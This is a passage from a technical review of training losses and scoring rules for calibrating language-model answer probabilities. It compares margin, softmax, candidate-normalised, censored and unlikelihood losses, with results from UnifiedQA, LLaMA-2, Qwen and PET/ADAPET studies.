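$$L_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{Y' \neq Y} \max\bigl(0,\; \tau + s(Y') - s(Y)\bigr)$$

Here $\tau$ is the margin by which the right answer should lead every other option. With $\tau = 1$, the first option leads the others by 0.92, 1.61 and 2.71. Only the lead of 0.92 is below the margin, so the loss is $1 - 0.92 = 0.08$. Training widens the gap between the first two options, and the other two have no effect.

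Jiang and colleagues chose these losses because models trained by maximum likelihood tend to favour short answers and common words. They took the margin loss from support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap. The classifiers' scores give reasonable probabilities only after rescaling.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Jiang and colleagues started from UnifiedQA, a model that already answered questions well. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) had built it by fine-tuning Google's T5 model on eight question-answering datasets, all converted to the same text format. Jiang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version for another 3,000 steps of 16 examples each, using seven multiple-choice datasets, mostly about school science and common sense.

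They tested on other datasets. The group they call MC-test covers reading comprehension, social situations and science. MT-test is the exam benchmark now known as MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. The table also includes results for the 11-billion-parameter version.

| Model | MC-test accuracy | MC-test ECE | MT-test accuracy | MT-test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA 3B | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.437 | 0.222 |
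| with softmax loss | 0.767 | 0.065 | 0.433 | 0.161 |
| with margin loss | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.431 | 0.144 |
| UnifiedQA 11B | 0.816 | 0.067 | 0.479 | 0.175 |
| with softmax loss | 0.823 | 0.041 | 0.488 | 0.129 |
| with margin loss | 0.819 | 0.034 | 0.485 | 0.107 |

On the 3B model, both losses reduced the ECE and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The margin loss cut the ECE by 40% on MC-test and 35% on MT-test. Both losses also reduced the ECE of two smaller models on MC-test. The ECE of GPT-2 large fell from 0.243 to 0.177 with the softmax loss and 0.123 with the margin loss. The ECE of BART fell from 0.166 to 0.097 with the softmax loss and 0.090 with the margin loss, but the margin loss also lowered BART's accuracy by three percentage points.

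Fine-tuning could greatly change the model's probabilities on a single question. When asked what process produces oxygen and sugar, the original model gave "respiration" a normalised probability of 1.00. After fine-tuning, it gave "photosynthesis" 0.83 and "respiration" 0.14. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, the model must have lost about as many right answers elsewhere as it gained in cases like this.

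These ECE figures are lower than the usual definition would give, because Jiang and colleagues put every option into the bins, including the ones the model rejected, whereas the standard ECE uses only the top answer. A model that is certain of every answer but right on only 43.7% of four-option questions has a standard ECE of 0.563. If all the options count, a quarter of them have confidence 1 and a gap of 0.563, and the other three quarters have confidence 0 and a gap of 0.188, so the ECE is 0.28. UnifiedQA's 0.222 on MT-test is therefore not far from what complete certainty would give.

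Jiang and colleagues show that the probabilities moved closer to the observed frequencies, but they report no log or Brier scores, so their results don't show whether the probabilities became more informative.

### Temperature scaling and paraphrasing

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence without retraining it. It divides every score by a single number $T$, the temperature, before normalising:

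$$P_T(Y \mid X) = \frac{e^{s(Y)/T}}{\sum_{Y' \in I(X)} e^{s(Y')/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The options keep the same ranking, so accuracy doesn't change. If there are two options and $T = 1.35$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.90. Developers choose the $T$ that minimises the log loss on held-out questions.

Jiang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the 3B model after margin training. Its ECE fell from 0.057 to 0.049 on MC-test and from 0.144 to 0.075 on MT-test. The 11B model's ECE fell less on MT-test, from 0.107 to 0.098, and rose slightly on MC-test, from 0.034 to 0.036.

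A temperature fitted on one set of questions may not suit another. When Jiang and colleagues combined all their corrections, the temperature fitted on the training datasets was 1.35, but the best value for MC-test was 1.13. The higher temperature overcorrected, leaving the model underconfident.

*Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) reports a much worse failure on Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, which had an ECE of about 23% on MMLU. A temperature fitted on MMLU's own training questions reduced the ECE to 12.5%, but one fitted on other question-answering datasets raised it to 31.0%. Adjusting the temperature worked better in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the responses people prefer. These models looked very badly calibrated, but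 a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations.

Jiang and colleagues also tried adding up the probabilities of several wordings of each option. In one example, the model assigned a probability of 0.04 to the right answer, "devoted", and 0.94 to "dedicated". To find such wordings automatically, they translated each option into German and back in many ways and kept the five most frequent results. This reduced the margin-trained model's ECE from 0.057 to 0.051 on MC-test and from 0.144 to 0.122 on MT-test.

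The 3B model's lowest calibration error on MC-test, 0.044, came from combining margin training, temperature scaling, paraphrases and a retrieved Wikipedia passage. Accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.748, mostly because of the retrieved text. On multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues applied these extra corrections only to margin-trained models, so their results don't show how much of the improvement temperature scaling alone would have achieved on the original UnifiedQA, with much less computation.

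### The missing control

UnifiedQA had been trained by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the full log loss of the right answer. The first table may not show that answer selection beats the log score, although Jiang and colleagues argue that their losses are better suited to questions with listed answers.

However, the models that Jiang and colleagues compare differ in more than the loss. The models trained on selection also had 3,000 extra training steps, partly on data that was new to them. According to Khashabi and colleagues' list, UnifiedQA had not trained on at least four of the seven datasets (QASC, Winogrande, CommonsenseQA and PIQA). A fair control would train UnifiedQA on the same questions for the same number of steps with the ordinary log loss. Jiang and colleagues did not include such a control for any of their models.

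The control might also have improved calibration. If UnifiedQA gives the right answer to a new question a probability of 0.01, the full log loss is 4.6 nats, so ordinary training also strongly corrects confident mistakes. But the control might instead have made the model more overconfident by repeating questions it had already learned. We can't tell from the published results which effect would have been larger.

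MC-test is also not fully independent of the model's training data. Its datasets were not used in the calibration training, but UnifiedQA had already been trained on other questions from at least three of them (RACE, MCTest and ARC). MT-test is a better test of calibration on new material, and the ECE fell by a similar proportion there.

The comparison between the softmax loss and the margin loss is much better controlled, because both runs started from the same model and used the same data. The margin loss, which unlike the softmax loss is not a log score, gave the lower ECE in all seven multiple-choice comparisons, which cover four models and several groups of datasets. Jiang and colleagues give no error bars, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

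### Why the margin loss is not proper

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, where A is right with probability 0.7. Let $d = s(A) - s(B)$ be A's lead. If A turns out right, the margin loss is $\max(0, \tau - d)$, and if B does, it is $\max(0, \tau + d)$. The expected loss is

$$E(d) = 0.7\max(0, \tau - d) + 0.3\max(0, \tau + d)$$

When the lead $d$ is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, both terms are active and the sum is $\tau - 0.4d$, which falls as $d$ grows. Above $\tau$, the first term is zero and the sum is $0.3(\tau + d)$, which rises as $d$ grows. Below $-\tau$, only the first term remains, and it grows as $d$ falls. The sum is therefore smallest at $d = \tau$.

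If A is right with probability 0.9 instead, the expected loss is $\tau - 0.8d$ up to the margin and $0.1(\tau + d)$ beyond it. The minimum is again at $d = \tau$, as it is for any probability above 0.5 and below 1. A model trained on the margin loss therefore learns which answer is more likely but not how much more likely.

A lead of $d$ corresponds to a normalised probability of $1/(1 + e^{-d})$. The table compares the best forecasts under the two losses, with a margin of 1.

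| True probability of A | Best lead, softmax loss | Resulting forecast | Best lead, margin loss | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.73 |

A developer could pick a margin that makes the forecast right for one true probability, such as ln 9 = 2.20 for 0.9, but that margin would be wrong for all the others. The number of options also matters. If the right answer leads each of three others by exactly 1, the margin loss is zero even though the answer's normalised probability is only 0.48.

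An improper loss gives the lowest ECE, possibly because it stops widening the right answer's lead once that lead is large enough. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the lead in a two-answer question, again with a margin of 1.

| Right answer's current lead | Push from softmax loss | Push from margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

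Both losses strongly correct a confident mistake. When the model already favors the right answer by a wide gap, the softmax loss still adds a little confidence each time, whereas the margin loss adds none. A large model gets most of its training questions right, so these small additions could accumulate and carry over to new questions. UnifiedQA was overconfident to begin with, so a loss that adds no confidence on easy questions would have an advantage.

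This is only a possible explanation. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how the leads changed during training or compare different margins, and they do not give the size of the margin they used. Raising the temperature still improved the margin-trained 3B model, so it was still overconfident. If the explanation is correct, the advantage should shrink or reverse for a model that starts out underconfident.

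### Building a list when the question has none

Answer selection needs a list of candidate answers, which most questions don't come with. When the answer is a phrase in a given passage, every phrase in the passage is a candidate, which is too many to score. To get a short list, Jiang and colleagues computed the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer and kept the ten most probable tokens that occur in the passage. They then scored the phrases that begin with those tokens, up to a length limit (for example, 20 tokens), and kept the five most probable phrases as the candidates.

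The 3B model's ECE fell only slightly, from 0.114 to 0.110 with the softmax loss and 0.112 with the margin loss, while its accuracy dropped from 0.401 to 0.394 and 0.391, respectively. Jiang and colleagues suggest that lists made this way are harder to calibrate than options written by people. The model's probabilities were more spread out over the phrases, with an average entropy of 0.40 compared with 0.13 on MC-test.

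Overlapping phrases may be part of the difficulty. One list contains both "head of government" and "head of government of a country", so the model has to divide probability between two versions of almost the same answer. The formulas for both losses also require the right answer to be on the list, but a search for the model's five most probable phrases may not find it.

Another approach is to collect the model's own mistakes. In *LitCab*, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) sampled answers from Llama2-7B, kept three wrong ones per question on tasks with short answers, and compared them with the reference answer. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained one extra linear layer that adjusts the logits. The average ECE over eight tasks fell from 0.137 to 0.093, and the average Brier score from 0.213 to 0.197. More than half of the drop in ECE came from one task, QAMPARI, where questions have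 several right answers.

The loss in LitCab is also a margin loss, but it works on probabilities instead of their logarithms and uses a margin of 1:

$$L = \sum_{Y'} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + \hat{p}(Y') - \hat{p}(Y)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Since $\hat{p}$ lies between 0 and 1, the expression inside the maximum is never negative, so the loss doesn't level off before the probabilities reach their limits. If A is right with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, the expected loss is $1 - 0.4(\hat{p}(A) - \hat{p}(B))$. This is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1 and B a probability of 0, which makes it completely overconfident.

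Calibration improved anyway, presumably because one small layer trained on little data stays far from that optimum. An improper loss can evidently lower both the ECE and the Brier score, so a good result on either does not show that the training objective rewards honest probabilities. Liu and colleagues did not compare their loss with a log score on the same sampled answers.

### Training on correct or incorrect

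Every answer is either correct or incorrect, so a developer can always use these two options as a complete list. The model answers the question and then judges whether its answer is correct. Training this judgement on the log loss gives the method a strictly proper objective, even when the original question has no list of possible answers. However, the method gives only the probability that one particular answer is right, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

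Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this format without any training. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and called the probability of "true" P(True). Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave reasonably calibrated judgements of its own answers when the prompt contained 20 worked examples. Without examples, its calibration was poor and most probabilities were close to 50%. On short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

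They did train the model to predict a related quantity, P(IK), which is the probability, before any answer has been proposed, that the model knows the answer. The model gave this prediction through an extra output head rather than in words. For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the hard labels together acted as a soft target of 2/3.

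The trained model was very well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA, its training dataset, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On LAMBADA, where the task is to guess the last word of a passage, training on TriviaQA alone gave a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data lowered the score to 0.108.

In *Calibration-Tuning*, Kapoor and colleagues then fine-tuned models to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The prompt ends with that question and the options "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The loss is the log loss of the right option, normalised over those two tokens only. Kapoor and colleagues say they normalise this way to keep probability from spreading to unrelated tokens, but the normalised loss does not penalise probability on those tokens.

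They trained LLaMA-2 7B in this way after ordinary instruction tuning. On MMLU, the ECE of its judgements fell from 15.3% to 12.1%, and the share of answers it judged correctly rose from 53% to 64%. The temperature fitted on MMLU's own questions had given an ECE of 12.5%, but the fine-tuned model had not been trained on MMLU.

The researchers used the original model to answer the questions and the fine-tuned copy only to judge those answers. When the copy did both, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 47.0% and the ECE rose to 13.6%. The copy gets different questions right than the original model does, so labels collected from the original no longer apply to the copy.

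The same group extended the method in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024). They collected about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and trained six models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families with small adapters. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, and the benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions lowered the average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%.

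OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers to open-ended questions. On five MMLU subjects, accuracy based on its grades differed from accuracy based on human grades by an average of 8.7 percentage points. A model trained on such labels learns the probability that the grader will accept an answer, which is close but not identical to the probability that the answer is correct.

The models could have learned only which topics are hard. To check, Kapoor and colleagues kept the questions and labels but replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting model did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. The judgement therefore depends partly on the topic and partly on the answer.

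The training carried over well to new subjects and question formats, but less reliably to programming, which the training data did not include. Kapoor and colleagues tested three models on 62 easy coding problems. They also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
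|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |

Calibration got worse for two of the three models, although all three became better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The test is small, and LLaMA-2 solved only two of the problems, so its AUROC means little.

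Later work got much lower calibration errors on familiar data. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict "yes" or "no" for whether an answer was correct, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss and one epoch on roughly 10,000 answers to MMLU questions. When it judged answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.017, compared with 0.219 for the same kind of question without training. Training on answers from eight models gave a similar ECE of 0.023 and raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.890.

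These results also bear on whether a model can predict its own mistakes better than another model can. Kadavath and colleagues had found that two models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's. Xiao and colleagues found no such advantage. When they trained two models to predict whether Llama 3 70B would answer a question correctly, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 72B's were right 78.2%. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 did. Developers can therefore train one strong model to judge the answers of many others, including models whose weights they cannot access.

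The method's main weakness is still its transfer to new datasets. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a model trained on TriviaQA. The two models had almost the same AUROC (0.896 and 0.895), so the MMLU-trained model ranked the answers about equally well and only its confidence levels were wrong. After they fitted a correction curve on 5% of the TriviaQA data, its ECE fell to 0.031.

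## What the loss leaves out when it is normalised over the listed answers

Kapoor and colleagues normalised their loss over the options "i" and "ii", whereas Xiao and colleagues trained on "yes" and "no" with the ordinary loss over the whole vocabulary. The two losses differ by one term, which depends only on the answer mass, the total probability the model gives to the listed answers.

### The answer-mass identity

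Write $M$ for the answer mass, so that the normalised probability $P_N(Y \mid X)$ from Jiang and colleagues is $P(Y \mid X)/M$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{-\log P(Y \mid X)}_{\text{full log loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\log P_N(Y \mid X)}_{\text{candidate-normalised log loss}} \;-\; \log M$$

The extra term, $-\log M$, is zero when the model puts all its probability on the listed answers and grows as probability moves to other text. The identity holds for answers of any length. Each answer should include its end marker, so that no text counts towards two answers.

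Suppose a question has two listed answers, A and B, which are right with probability 0.7 and 0.3. Model 1 gives them those probabilities. Model 2 gives them 0.35 and 0.15 and puts the remaining 0.5 on unlisted text.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A and B | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.15 |
| Answer mass M | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normalised probabilities | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| Expected normalised loss | 0.611 | 0.611 |
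| −ln M | 0 | 0.693 |
| Expected full loss | 0.611 | 1.304 |

The normalised loss is the same for both models, although Model 2 would write something off the list half the time.

The candidate-normalised score is therefore proper but not strictly proper for the whole distribution. If $q$ is the true distribution over the listed answers, the expected normalised loss is $H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, P_N)$, which is lowest when the split among the candidates is right, whatever the value of $M$. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, prove more generally that when a strictly proper score is applied to a forecast renormalised within some region, any forecast proportional to the truth inside that region achieves the best expected score. They find it remarkable that such a score is insensitive to the region's total probability, even though computing the score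 requires it.

If the right answer is always on the list, the expected full loss is $H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, P_N) - \log M$. The last two terms both reach their minimum of zero when $P_N = q$ and $M = 1$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both losses therefore lead to the same forecast among the candidates. Any difference in that forecast must come from finite data, limited capacity or questions whose right answer is missing from the list.

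### Gradients for one-token answers

When every answer is a single token, the sum over the whole vocabulary cancels out of the normalised loss:

$$L_N = -z_y + \log \sum_{j \in I(X)} e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the normalised loss is $p_k/M - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$ on the logit of a listed token $k$ and zero on the logit of every unlisted token. The full loss is the sum of the normalised loss and the mass term, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Here are the gradients for Model 2 when A turns out to be right.

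| Token | Probability | Normalised loss | Mass term | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.65 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| all others, summed | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The mass term's gradient would be the same if B had been right, so it gives the model no information about which answer to prefer. The gradient also shrinks in proportion to $1 - M$, so the two losses train a model almost identically once it reliably answers from the list. Sorensen and colleagues' fine-tuned models put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, so for short answers in a fixed format, the choice of loss probably matters most early in training.

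During that early period, the full loss can disturb a split that is already correct. In the table, the mass term raises A's logit more than B's, even though the two probabilities are in the right ratio. If the logits could move independently, training Model 2 on the full loss would first make it overconfident in A relative to B, then gradually correct this as $M$ approached 1. A short training run might stop before the correction is complete.

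The normalised loss has the opposite weakness: it doesn't train $M$ towards any particular value. It leaves the unlisted logits unchanged, but $M$ still changes when the listed logits do. For Model 2, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ raises $M$ by about 0.03$\eta$ when A is right and lowers it by about 0.07$\eta$ when B is right. Since A is right 70% of the time, these changes cancel on average (0.7 × 0.03 = 0.3 × 0.07). In a real network the tokens also share parameters, so training can raise or lower $M$.

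As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out, cross-entropy has no separate penalty for particular wrong tokens, so the full loss pushes a wrong answer down no more than any other token with the same probability. For Model 2, the normalised loss pushes B down twice as hard as the full loss does. The difference is greater when $M$ is small. If a model gives A a probability of 0.007 and B a probability of 0.003, the gradient on B is 0.003 under the full loss and 0.30 under the normalised loss.

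### Longer answers

When answers have several tokens, the normalised loss does give some unlisted text a gradient. Computing an answer's log probability involves subtracting a normaliser at every token, the logarithm of a sum over the vocabulary. All candidates share the normaliser at the first token, so it cancels. Once two answers diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so their normalisers no longer cancel.

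To write this as a formula, let $h$ be the text of an answer so far, and let $Q(h)$ be the total normalised probability of the candidates that begin with $h$. Let $R(h)$ be 1 if the right answer begins with $h$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient on the logit of the next token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_N}{\partial z_{h,v}} = \bigl(R(h) - Q(h)\bigr)\,p(v \mid h) \;-\; \bigl(R(hv) - Q(hv)\bigr)$$

At the start of the answer, $R$ and $Q$ are both 1 and the first part disappears. Unlisted tokens never contribute to the second part.

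Suppose the candidates are "New York" and "Los Angeles", each two tokens long (ignoring the end marker), and "New York" is correct. The model gives "New York" a probability of 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 and "Los Angeles" 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, so the normalised probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Gradient, full loss | Gradient, normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | New | 0.40 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
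| nothing | Los | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| nothing | all others | 0.35 | +0.35 | 0 |
| New | York | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| New | all others | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Los | Angeles | 0.80 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Los | all others | 0.20 | 0 | −0.08 |

After "New", the normalised loss lowers the unlisted continuations, as the full loss does. After "Los", it raises them, because making "Los Alamos" more likely makes "Los Angeles" less likely. If the candidates were "New York" and "New Orleans", the normalisers would cancel for one more token, and "New" would get no gradient.

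The full-loss column has zeros because the model reads only the right answer's text during training, so it never computes what would follow "Los". If a wrong answer appears in neither the prompt nor the completion, its probability can change only through shared parameters and through the tokens it would have needed where the answers diverge. Multiple-choice prompts usually print all the options, so in that format the model at least reads the wrong answers.

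In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) compared ways of training that differ in this respect. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and science. One method trained only on the text of the right answer and never showed the model the wrong ones. Another put all the options in the prompt and trained the model to produce the letter of the right one. A third replaced the model's output layer with a single scoring vector, scored each option separately, and took a softmax over the scores.

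The scoring method beat letter generation by 2–3% in accuracy for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, but the two methods did not differ significantly above 3 billion parameters. One would expect this pattern if the choice of loss matters mainly when capacity is limited. However, the methods also differ in their prompts and output layers, and Sood and Savelka measured accuracy rather than calibration. A model with the scoring layer also no longer assigns probabilities to text, so it has no answer mass to compare.

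Wang, Lou and colleagues (*MSL*, 2025) tested the mass term more directly. They fine-tuned language models to recommend products by writing the title of the item a user would choose next, and split the full log loss into two parts. At each token, the first part rewards probability on any token that could continue a real title, and the second rewards probability on the right token among those tokens. The first part dominated the gradient throughout training. When they trained on the second part alone, the loss on picking the right item fell much faster.

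Dropping the loss term for the total probability of valid titles raised NDCG@10, a measure of how high the right item appears in the top ten, by an average of 42.24% on four datasets. Some of that gain may come from another change, an adjustable temperature that keeps the new loss's gradients from becoming too small. Wang and colleagues suggest restricting the model to valid tokens when it generates a title, so that it recommends only real products.

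They also argue that the full loss trains the model wrongly on titles that are not in the catalogue. A fan of *Iron Man* would probably enjoy a future "Iron Man 4", but the full loss lowers that title's probability, as it does for any other unlisted text. If the model is forecasting which available item the user will choose, lowering it is correct, because nobody can choose a film that does not exist. It would do harm if, through shared parameters, training against "Iron Man 4" also made similar titles in the catalogue less likely.

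Their loss normalises at every token, so it differs slightly from the one Jiang and colleagues used. In the two-city example, the valid first tokens are "New" and "Los", and only one valid token can follow each. Normalising token by token gives "New York" a probability of 0.40/0.65 = 0.615, whereas dividing the whole answer's probability by $M$ gives 0.6. Both losses are log scores of a proper distribution over the candidates, so they have the same optimum. However, the token-by-token loss gives unlisted tokens no gradient at any step. Wang and colleagues measured ranking rather than calibration.

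### Conditional and censored scores

Economists faced the same choice when they wanted to grade forecasts of financial losses only in the range that matters for risk. *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2011) proposed two scores for such a region. The conditional likelihood score renormalises the forecast within the region and ignores outcomes outside it. The censored likelihood score keeps the original probabilities and treats everything outside the region as one outcome. If the region is the candidate set, the conditional score is the candidate-normalised log score.

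The difference matters when the right answer is sometimes missing from the list. Suppose that out of 100 similar questions, A is right 56 times, B 24 times and an unlisted answer 20 times.

| Loss | If listed answer Y is right | If an unlisted answer is right | Best probabilities for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −log P(Y) | −log of that answer's probability | 0.56 and 0.24 |
| Conditional | −log P(Y) + log M | 0 | any two in the ratio 7 to 3 |
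| Censored | −log P(Y) | −log(1 − M) | 0.56 and 0.24 |

The censored loss trains the model to account for the 20% of cases where the list omits the right answer, without requiring it to predict which unlisted answer is right. If the right answer is always listed, the censored loss equals the full loss.

A developer might instead drop the 20 questions without a listed answer and train on the other 80 with the full log loss. The probabilities that minimise the loss are then 0.70 and 0.30, which are too high for new questions of the same kind. This is equivalent to using a weighted log score, an earlier proposal that counts only outcomes inside a chosen region, here the listed answers, and doesn't renormalise. That score is improper because a forecaster can improve it by moving probability into the region.

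In *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (2008), an earlier version of their article, Diks and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of 2,000 outcomes from a normal distribution and scored two forecasts on outcomes below −2.5. One forecast was the correct normal distribution, and the other was a Student-t distribution with more probability on extreme values. The weighted log score almost always favoured the Student-t forecast. The conditional and censored scores both favoured the correct one, and the censored score separated the two forecasts more clearly.

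Holzmann and Klar show how the two scores are related. Let $z$ be 1 if the outcome is in the region and 0 if not. The censored loss is the conditional loss plus a log loss for this yes-or-no event:

$$L_{\text{censored}} = L_{\text{conditional}} \;-\; z \log M \;-\; (1 - z)\log(1 - M)$$

With $z = 1$, this is the answer-mass identity. Holzmann and Klar prove that any strictly proper score for the yes-or-no event would also make the loss depend on $M$. One alternative they discuss adds $M - 1 - \log M$ when the outcome is in the region and $M$ when it is not. For a listed answer at $M = 0.5$, it adds a penalty of 0.193 instead of the log score's 0.693, so a developer can weaken the mass term and keep the score proper.

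de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, illustrate the purpose of censoring with a vase that holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He believes the numbers are one, four and one, while his friend Pam believes they are two, one and three. Pam's forecast is closer to the truth overall, by 0.203 nats of KL divergence, because she is right about the blue balls. But only the silver ball matters to Jim, and he has its probability exactly right. If we treat orange and blue as one outcome, his divergence from the truth is zero and Pam's is 0.070. The conditional score can't separate them, because a list with one candidate always gives that candidate a normalised probability of 1.

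de Punder and colleagues also prove that a test based on the censored log score is the most powerful one for deciding between two fixed forecasts of a region, while a test based on the conditional score is not. The conditional score discards information about how often outcomes fall inside the region. Forecasters still use the censored score, for example in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), where it shows whether a correction improves both tails of a forecast or only shifts probability between them.

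*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) explains that a censored score is strict only for the censored distribution. For a language model, the censored score determines the probability of each listed answer and the total probability of all other text, but not how the model spreads that total over the unlisted text.

### PET and ADAPET

Two methods from 2020 and 2021 allow a rough test of what the outside mass contributes. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) introduced Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), which turns a classification task into a sentence with a blank for a language model to fill in. To test whether one sentence follows from another, the input might be "Oil prices fall back? ___, Oil prices rise", with "Yes" and "No" as the possible labels. PET takes a softmax over the label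 words only and trains on the log loss of the right one. It also adds a small language-modelling loss, but never at the blank, so this loss does not train the answer mass directly.

Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, objected that a word such as "oil" should have a low probability in the blank, but PET gives it no gradient there. The ordinary full loss would lower "oil" but would treat the wrong label "Yes" no differently. Their method, ADAPET, takes the softmax over the whole vocabulary and adds a penalty for each wrong label:

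$$L = -\log p(y^*) \;-\; \sum_{y \neq y^*} \log\bigl(1 - p(y)\bigr)$$

Here $y^*$ is the right label. The penalty is an unlikelihood loss, a term that lowers the probability of named wrong tokens.

This loss is proper because it is a sum of binary log scores. For each label, the model in effect forecasts whether that label is right and pays the log loss on the outcome. If label $y$ is right with probability $q_y$, the expected loss is

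$$\sum_y \Bigl[-q_y \log p(y) - (1 - q_y)\log\bigl(1 - p(y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Each bracket has its only minimum at $p(y) = q_y$, and the model can reach all these minima at once. Minimising the loss therefore determines both the answer mass and the split. In the example with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, Model 1 has an expected loss of 1.222 and Model 2 has 1.547.

Tam and colleagues also write their objective as the log probability of the right label minus the log probabilities of the wrong ones, and treat the two forms as equivalent, but they aren't. If there are two labels and A is right 70% of the time, the expected value of the second objective is $0.4\,(\log p(A) - \log p(B))$, which grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero. It would therefore reward complete certainty in A, even though B is sometimes right.

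When A is right for Model 2, the penalty doubles the gradient on B from 0.15 to 0.30 and lowers the total gradient on unlisted tokens from 0.50 to 0.41. But the penalty is weak for wrong labels that already have a low probability. Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020) met this problem in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* when they searched the vocabulary for words to represent topics such as "Health". Binary cross-entropy over the full vocabulary chose generally likely words such as "the" and "Your", because each word had such a low probability that examples from other topics added almost nothing to the loss. A criterion based on likelihood ratios found relevant words, but some were rare fragments, such as "phylogen" for "Science", because the criterion ignored overall likelihood.

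ADAPET has a second component, label conditioning, in which the model predicts words of the input from the label instead of the label from the input. It inserts a label into the blank and hides some words of the input. If the label is right, the model learns to predict the hidden words, and if the label is wrong, the model learns not to predict them.

Tam and colleagues trained on 32 labelled examples per task from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The full method averaged 77.3 on the development sets, while PET with one pattern and no unlabelled data averaged 74.2. Removing label conditioning gives a closer comparison of the two label losses. This table shows their results with the first pattern for each task. RTE and CB test whether one text follows from another, while BoolQ and MultiRC contain questions about a passage.

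| Task and measure | PET | ADAPET without label conditioning | Full ADAPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, accuracy | 77.5 | 78.1 | 79.4 |
| RTE, accuracy | 57.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| MultiRC, exact match | 26.5 | 37.0 | 38.6 |
| CB, accuracy | 75.0 | 75.0 | 91.1 |
| CB, F1 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 88.1 |

The full-vocabulary loss did much better on RTE and MultiRC. On CB, its accuracy was the same but its F1, which combines precision and recall, was lower. Label conditioning made the largest difference on RTE and CB.

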